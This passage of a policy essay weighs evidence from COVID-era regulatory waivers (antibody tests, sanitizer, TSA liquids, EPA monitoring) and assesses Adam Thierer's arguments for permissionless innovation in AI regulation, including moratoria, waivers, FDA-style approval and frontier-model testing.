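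Shuren and Stenzel wrote in the New England Journal of Medicine in February 2021 that with hindsight "we would not have permitted serology [antibody] tests to be marketed" without review (quoted in Oakes, 2021, *CDRH officials dissect early-pandemic test guidance missteps*). They also blamed government officials who had promoted the tests as a way to reopen the economy, and insurance coverage for uses that science did not support. But they accepted that "our March 16 policy allowed it to happen" (quoted in Quartz, *The FDA regrets flooding the market with Covid-19 antibody tests*).

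Within six weeks, the FDA had been both too strict with skilled laboratories and too lenient with unknown manufacturers. The Mercatus brief treats the suspension of a rule as an admission against the agency's own interest. Shuren and Stenzel's confession doesn't qualify as one, because they end it by defending the FDA's power to review tests. The Cancer Institute's laboratory results are better evidence for what they say.

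Permissionless innovation relies on ex post rules, such as liability and recalls, which act after harm occurs. Ex ante rules require approval or safeguards before a product is used. The antibody tests were a hard case for the ex post approach because demand was frantic and buyers couldn't judge quality. The FDA corrected its policy within seven weeks. But West and colleagues note that nobody recalled the inaccurate tests already sold, and a patient who got a false result in April had little chance of finding out. Shuren and Stenzel proposed having independent evaluation ready before the next outbreak, which would speed up review and so reduce the temptation to skip it.

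### Hand sanitizer in factories and airports

Sanitizer was so scarce in March 2020 that the FDA let distilleries and other businesses make it without meeting all the usual drug manufacturing rules. They had to register with the agency and follow a simple recipe based on ethanol or isopropyl alcohol. In May and June, 15 adults in Arizona and New Mexico were hospitalized with poisoning after swallowing sanitizer that contained methanol, an alcohol that can blind or kill, and four of them died.

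The relaxed rules never permitted methanol as an ingredient. The FDA found methanol mostly in products from Mexico, and in January 2021 it placed all alcohol-based sanitizer from there on an import alert. Unlawful imports therefore look like the main cause of the poisonings. The waiver may have contributed indirectly by getting shoppers used to unfamiliar brands, but the poisonings are weak evidence against letting a distillery make sanitizer to the FDA's recipe.

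Methanol poisoning becomes apparent within days, and a hospital can confirm it with a blood test. Attacks with liquid explosives, the danger behind the airport limit on liquids, are much rarer. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) limited carry-on liquids to 3.4-ounce containers in 2006, after British police reported a plot to blow up airliners with liquid explosives. In March 2020 it began letting each passenger carry one 12-ounce bottle of sanitizer. The exception ended with the federal health emergency on 11 May 2023. CEI points out that no attack involved sanitizer in those three years.

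Three years without an attack provide very little evidence about the rate of such a rare event. If attacks happen independently at an average rate of *r* a year, the chance of seeing none in three years is e^(−3*r*), which falls to 5 percent when *r* is about 1. The 95 percent upper bound on the rate is therefore about one attack a year, and nobody thinks the true rate is anywhere near that high. In general, the bound is about 3 divided by the number of years observed, so the TSA would need 150 years without an attack to rule out a rate of one every 50 years with the same confidence.

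If larger bottles led to one attack every 50 years, there would still be a 94 percent chance of three years without one. Someone who was initially 50 percent sure that the limit prevented attacks at that rate, and otherwise thought it prevented none, should still be 48.5 percent sure after those three years. The waiver also covered only one product, and far fewer people than usual were flying for much of that time. By the same arithmetic, the TSA can't use years without an attack to prove that the limit works.

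CEI also argues that the rule lacked a sound basis from the start. Within weeks of the arrests, British officials told The New York Times that early accounts of the plot had been embellished. The suspects had no airline tickets and had never succeeded in making a liquid explosive. But in 2009 a British jury convicted three of them of conspiring to blow up airliners, so the intention was real. Whether a 3.4-ounce limit is sensible depends on how much explosive an attacker needs and what airport scanners can detect, and three years of allowing larger sanitizer bottles provide no information about either.

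### Pollution monitoring

On 26 March 2020 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) announced that it would not normally seek penalties from companies that missed routine monitoring and reporting because of the pandemic. The agency was allowing for staff shortages, not judging whether the monitoring was worthwhile. Limits on emissions stayed in force, and the policy ended that August.

In *How the Suspension of EPA Regulations Fails to Recognize the COVID-19 Crisis*, written for the Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group, Proville (2020) objected that the EPA was trusting companies to obey the law and report their own pollution. Proville cited White House budget office estimates that 39 major EPA rules issued over the decade to September 2016 brought roughly $4 to $13 in benefits for every dollar they cost, and concluded from this that each dollar the policy saved would cost society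 $4 to $13.

That conclusion overstates the loss. The ratio is an average for entire rules, so it would apply to the waiver only if companies that skipped a test also stopped controlling their pollution. Many had already installed the equipment and had little reason to switch it off. The loss depends on how many companies took advantage of the lighter supervision to pollute more, which the budget office's figures don't measure.

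Proville's argument is stronger on who bears the risk. A patient who chooses a video visit accepts its drawbacks in return for its convenience. When a factory pollutes more, the company saves money, while its neighbors breathe the extra pollution without having agreed to it and usually without knowing. Proville added that dirty air aggravates heart and lung disease, conditions that put people at higher risk from COVID-19.

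Suspending monitoring also leaves less evidence of whether the suspension did harm, because the missing measurements are the ones that would have revealed a violation. Public air monitors kept running, but lockdowns cut traffic and industrial output at the same time, so cleaner air in April 2020 doesn't mean that every plant complied with pollution limits. To separate the two effects, a researcher could use the difference-in-differences method of the telehealth studies, comparing places with many industrial plants to places with few. The comparison is fragile because the virus and the lockdowns affected industrial and non-industrial places differently that spring. Deaths are even harder to attribute to the policy, since heart and lung disease can take years to develop and the policy lasted about five months.

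## How the argument is extended to AI, and the objections

Thierer was arguing before the pandemic that AI should be left largely free of advance controls. In *Problems with precautionary principle-minded tech regulation & a Federal Robotics Commission* (Robohub, 2014), he wrote that innovators should be considered "innocent until proven guilty" unless a thorough benefit-cost analysis showed a clear need for immediate restraints. *Artificial Intelligence and Public Policy* (Thierer, Castillo O'Sullivan and Russell, 2017), a Mercatus study, applied permissionless innovation to AI. The 2020 waivers could therefore only add evidence for a view he already held, and he has seldom used them that way.

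### From the pandemic to AI, text by text

The April 2020 brief does not discuss AI. McLaughlin and colleagues asked whether other rules might go from "merely unnecessary to actively harmful" in a future crisis, but they meant existing rules.

The clearest link is a footnote in *Governing Emerging Technology in an Age of Policy Fragmentation and Disequilibrium* (2022), which Thierer wrote for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank. The paper is about emerging technology in general, with AI as one example. Thierer complains that Congress never clears out old rules and lists "fresh start" initiatives among the remedies experts have recommended, citing the Mercatus brief in the footnote. To support the complaint, he cites a 2017 survey by the consultancy Deloitte, which found that 68 percent of federal regulations had never changed and 17 percent had changed only once.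 This is fair evidence of neglect, although some rules stay the same because they still work.

A month later, Thierer applied the reasoning about hidden costs directly to AI in *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022). He argues that firms learn by trying things, making mistakes and improving their designs. A rule that demands proof of safety first prevents the trials that would show how to make a product better or safer. The 2020 brief also relies on hidden costs, but the 2022 essay takes its examples from nuclear power, nanotechnology and aviation, and never mentions the waivers.

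*Getting AI Innovation Culture Right* (Thierer, 2023) draws on the history of telephones and broadcasting. In 1959 an economist was ridiculed for telling the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) that it should auction the airwaves, which it did not begin to do until the 1990s. Computing, by contrast, was "born free" of any special regulator, and by 2021 the digital economy made up 10.3 percent of American output.

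Thierer's (2022) list of his AI writings, last updated in April 2025, has more than 100 entries, and none has the pandemic in its title. His 2025 testimony to a House subcommittee doesn't mention the pandemic either. Stratmann's (2025) Mercatus comment on federal AI rules, in *Request for Information*, advises agencies to "avoid bespoke waivers when a model template solves the problem", but it doesn't mention the pandemic either.

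The waivers and AI are therefore connected mostly by shared premises. In both cases Thierer assumes that the losses caused by restraint are hidden, that rules stay in force after the reasons for them are gone, and that whoever wants a rule should have to justify it. But Fresh Start would have made officials justify bringing back rules that people had lived under for years, while for AI Thierer wants lawmakers to justify a rule before anyone has lived under it.

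### Moratorium, review and remedies

Thierer (2024) asked Congress for a "learning period moratorium" in testimony to its Joint Economic Committee titled *Artificial Intelligence and Its Potential to Fuel Economic Growth and Improve Governance*. Congress would block any new general-purpose AI regulator, any new licensing scheme and "open-ended algorithmic liability", and would override conflicting state laws. Meanwhile, 439 federal departments would review their existing rules to find those that overburden AI and those that already address the harms people fear. Congress could then fill specific gaps.

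This review is the closest of Thierer's AI proposals to Fresh Start, but it lacks the independent commission. McLaughlin and colleagues wanted outside experts because agencies have a stake in their own rules. Under Thierer's proposal, the agencies would review themselves, and his own testimony gives a reason to doubt that they would do it well. He says the FCC mostly ignores a Communications Act provision that already puts the burden of proof on anyone who opposes a new communications technology.

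For harms that do occur, Thierer relies on ex post remedies. His 2025 testimony, *AI Regulation and the Future of US Leadership*, lists laws on deceptive practices and civil rights, product recalls, suits over defective products, and the common law. These are real powers, but a ban on "open-ended" liability could stop legislatures from strengthening them. The internet's success also doesn't show that liability is an adequate substitute for advance rules, because Congress spared the internet such rules and reduced its liability as well. Thierer credits much of the internet's growth to Section 230, a 1996 provision that shields websites from liability for what their users post.

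By 2025 Thierer was mainly concerned with state AI laws. Lawmakers had introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in under five months, and he warned that a start-up could face hundreds of different definitions and compliance duties. Frazier and Thierer (2025), in *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, explained a provision in a large House bill that would have barred states and cities from enforcing AI laws. Thierer said that states could still pass rules that applied to all technologies alike, provided they did not interfere with interstate AI commerce. The moratorium was not enacted. In a later podcast, *State AI Laws, Preemption and Health Innovation with Adam Thierer*, he discussed inventories of existing rules and "sandboxes", in which firms test products under relaxed rules while regulators watch.

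### Waivers for AI firms

A sandbox is close to a regulatory waiver, and some recent proposals explicitly include waivers. In September 2025 the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy (2025) invited the public to name federal rules that unnecessarily hinder AI. The same month Senator Ted Cruz introduced the SANDBOX Act, which would let AI firms apply for temporary waivers from federal rules. In its response to the White House, the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) urged agencies to use waivers, pilot programs and conditional approvals, and to gather evidence while using them.

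Self-driving cars are the best example. Federal safety standards require controls such as a foot brake, which makes little sense in a car with no human driver. A manufacturer can seek an exemption if its design is at least as safe, but the process is slow. According to ICLE, General Motors applied in January 2018, regulators took 15 months to ask for public comment, and the company withdrew in 2020 without a decision. Exemptions also cover only 2,500 vehicles per manufacturer each year. The R Street Institute (2025) wants to raise that limit to at least 100,000 and give regulators six months to decide.

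The pandemic argument fits this case well, because the rules are old and an exemption would show what is lost by keeping them. A larger exemption would also provide much better evidence of safety. Suppose each car drives 50,000 miles a year and human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million miles. A fleet of 2,500 cars that was no safer than human drivers would average 1.25 fatal crashes a year and have a 29 percent chance of having none. A fleet of 100,000 such cars would average 50, so a much lower count would be good evidence that the cars were safer than human drivers. But the larger fleet would expose far more pedestrians and other drivers to the risk, and they have not agreed to take part.

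Consumer and privacy groups rejected the White House's premise. Public Citizen's *Comment on OSTP's Request for Information* calls it "misleading to claim that federal rules are holding AI back", and EPIC's *Comments from the Electronic Privacy Information Center* urges the White House to withdraw the request. The General Motors case shows that Public Citizen's claim is too sweeping. Its objection that waivers could weaken civil-rights enforcement and environmental review of data centers is stronger, since those rules protect people who gain nothing from the waiver.

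### New rules have no record

The waivers mostly affected rules that had been in force for years. Most of the AI rules in dispute are new or only proposed, so nobody can suspend them and observe the effects. Evidence that an old law kept hospitals from adding useful beds does little to show whether a state should require employers to audit hiring software.

Thierer's best reply is that a new rule has no track record, but the type of rule it belongs to does. If licensing protected telephone and broadcasting monopolies for decades, lawmakers should expect an AI license to protect large AI companies. That is a reasonable starting assumption, but Thierer chose which industries to count. A fairer sample would include cases in which dropping advance review went badly, as it did with antibody tests.

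He could add that a bad new rule is hard to remove. An essay in Lawfare, which covers law and security, warns that legal mistakes "once made are not easily corrected". This is a good argument for writing expiry dates into new rules, but a weaker one for having no new rules. ICLE recommends both expiry dates and compulsory reviews for future AI regulation.

The proposed national moratorium on state AI laws would also make it harder to learn from regulation, because it would leave researchers with no states to compare, as happened with the license waivers. If New York City requires bias audits of hiring software and other cities do not, researchers can compare the cities.

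ICLE's partial answer is that developers can't train a separate model for each state, so a California law on training data in effect applies everywhere. Such a law imposes costs on people who had no vote on it, and it leaves no unaffected states to compare with California. The case for a single national policy is therefore stronger for rules on how companies build models than for rules on how employers, landlords or hospitals use them.

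### Harms that can't be undone

A government can usually end a waiver that goes wrong, as the FDA did with antibody tests. It might not be able to correct some AI harms even that much. Once a company publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), anyone can keep a copy, and no one can recall every copy.

ICLE replies with the economic idea of option value, the benefit of keeping a choice open until better information arrives. Regulators who wait can still act later, whereas a premature rule may impose "irreversible regulatory costs". This logic is sound, but it also applies to irreversible harms. Suppose a new system has a 1 percent chance of causing a permanent loss of 1,000 over the next two years, after which everyone will know whether the danger was real. Waiting has an expected loss of 10. A rule that prevents the loss costs 2 a year, so it is worth having if it expires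 after two years, at a total cost of 4. If the danger proves imaginary but the rule lasts 20 years anyway, it costs 40, and waiting would have been better. The two choices break even if the rule lasts five years. Thierer's complaint about rules that never go away is therefore a serious objection to permanent AI rules but a much weaker one to temporary rules.

Thierer and ICLE both cite the Commercial Space Launch Amendments Act of 2004 as a successful moratorium. According to ICLE, the act barred most safety rules for space tourism until 2023 unless a serious accident occurred. Passengers could risk their own lives if they consented after a written warning from the operator, but the Federal Aviation Administration still had to license every launch to protect the public. Thierer would rule out new licensing for AI, so his moratorium goes further than the law he cites.

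### An FDA for AI

Much of Thierer's writing since 2023 opposes making developers obtain approval before releasing powerful AI systems. He and Chilson attacked such proposals in *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"*. Supporters see such approval as normal for dangerous industries. The AI Now Institute's *Why an Independent Agency and Why the FDA* quotes Anderljung and colleagues comparing it to licensing in air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking.

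In a draft paper, Daniel Carpenter (2024), a Harvard political scientist who studies the FDA, allowed that the critics "may have it right". But he wanted people to settle first what an FDA-style regime would involve, since the phrase could mean licensing, screening or almost any regulation. In *An FDA for AI*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) conclude that approval rules, "simplistically applied", would be a poor fit for the most advanced AI. Unlike a drug, an AI model is hard to define as a product, and many parties build, adapt and deploy it. Its harms may spread from one place to another, and nobody can reliably estimate how likely they are.

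This supports Thierer's opposition to copying the FDA, but for different reasons. Carpenter and Ezell identify problems of fit, some of which also weaken his alternative. If many companies contribute to a harm that spreads, a court will struggle to decide who caused it and who should pay. Carpenter and Ezell think that better tests and lessons from other forms of AI regulation could ease the difficulties. A legislature also doesn't have to choose between ex ante and ex post rules. The FDA reviews products beforehand and can still warn sellers or stop imports afterwards.

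Rosner and Bakir object more broadly that setting precaution against innovation caricatures precaution. Thierer's own sources lend this some support. In *The Proper Governance Default for AI*, he writes that the precautionary principle may block inventions until their creators prove they "will not cause any theoretical harms", a standard nothing could meet. He then quotes the 1998 Wingspread Statement, which calls only for "precautionary measures" when an activity threatens harm and the science is not fully settled. A warning label or a monitoring requirement could satisfy it. Thierer does acknowledge many hybrids between precaution and innovation, and says he is arguing about where the law should start. On that reading, the dispute is over how much evidence of danger is needed to justify a given level of restraint.

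### Thierer's exception and medical software

Thierer would accept strict precaution where the harm is "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic, or directly threatening to life and limb" (*The Proper Governance Default for AI*). He thinks autonomous weapons meet this standard and that some police profiling software may.

The scope of the exception depends on whether "or" means that any one item on the list is enough. If it does, the exception covers cars, drugs and medical devices, and is much wider than its author's tone suggests. If a harm must be both highly probable and catastrophic, the exception leaves out unlikely disasters, which are the main reason anyone wants precaution about advanced AI.

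Medical software qualifies on the generous reading, because a wrong diagnosis can kill. The Pew Charitable Trusts' *How FDA Regulates Artificial Intelligence in Medical Products* notes that such products have sometimes given inaccurate and potentially harmful treatment recommendations, partly because of biased data. Pew's earlier *Artificial Intelligence Has Helped to Guide Pandemic Response, But Requires Adequate Regulation* (2021) drew a different lesson from COVID-19. It accepted that AI had been valuable in the crisis but argued that its use in health care showed a need for suitable FDA oversight.

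Liability alone is a weak safeguard here, for much the same reason as with antibody tests. A hospital can't easily judge an algorithm's accuracy from the seller's figures, and a patient may never learn why it missed their tumor.

But the FDA designed its old approval process for fixed devices such as pacemakers, and a significant change requires a new review. Software that could improve with every batch of scans may therefore stay at its first, less accurate version. According to ICLE, the agency addressed this problem in guidance it finalized in December 2024. A manufacturer can describe its planned changes in advance, along with how it will test and monitor them, and then make them without a new application each time. Like the license waivers, this removes a repeat approval for someone who has already been approved once. It keeps the precaution that Thierer's exception permits while removing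 much of the delay he objects to.

Besides the need for approval, Medicare's billing rules may also discourage doctors from adopting AI tools, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Response to the Office of Science and Technology Policy's Request for Information* (2025). As with telehealth, changing those rules would mean spending public money, so the tools' value matters as well as their safety.

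### Testing frontier models before release

The exception is harder to apply to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. A law might require the companies that build them to assess the risks, submit to outside testing and have evaluators working inside them. It might also let the government block risky training, and it might make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

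The feared harms are catastrophic and perhaps irreversible, but nobody has shown that they are highly probable. In his American Enterprise Institute paper, Thierer says existential risks need more immediate attention and regulatory focus than other concerns. But two years later, he dismissed many AI bills as resting on "far-fetched hypotheticals and dystopian sci-fi plots". He also expects critics to prove a risk with proper analysis before the law acts on it. If a catastrophe is rare, a few years without one would prove almost nothing either way, as with liquids on aircraft.

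Compulsory testing partly resolves this. Outsiders can't analyze the risks of an unreleased model unless its developer gives them access, so a testing law would help produce the evidence Thierer asks for. It would also delay a release by weeks or months, a modest drawback if the harm could be permanent. The power to block training is much closer to the licensing he opposes, and he would need stronger evidence to accept it. Thierer (2023) also objects to unilateral restraint in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, calling bans and pauses "largely futile" because rival nations will not agree to them. That argument has some force against long delays, but less against testing, which lets development continue.

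Leading companies that support such rules are themselves accused of wanting requirements their smaller rivals can't afford. In October 2025 David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, accused the AI company Anthropic of pursuing a strategy of regulatory capture. This accusation relies on the same interest-group theory that McLaughlin and colleagues used to explain certificate-of-need laws, and it deserves equal consideration. A company that asks the government to restrain it seems to be speaking against its own interest, much as an agency does when it suspends its own rule, but the request may benefit the company if the restraint also keeps out competitors. In that case, the request is weaker evidence that the danger is real.

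The charge doesn't show that the danger is imaginary, though, because a company can be right about a risk and still profit from the remedy. A law that applied only to the most capable models would spare most small developers, and letting several independent evaluators do the testing would reduce the risk of a single bottleneck like the one that delayed virus tests in February 2020.
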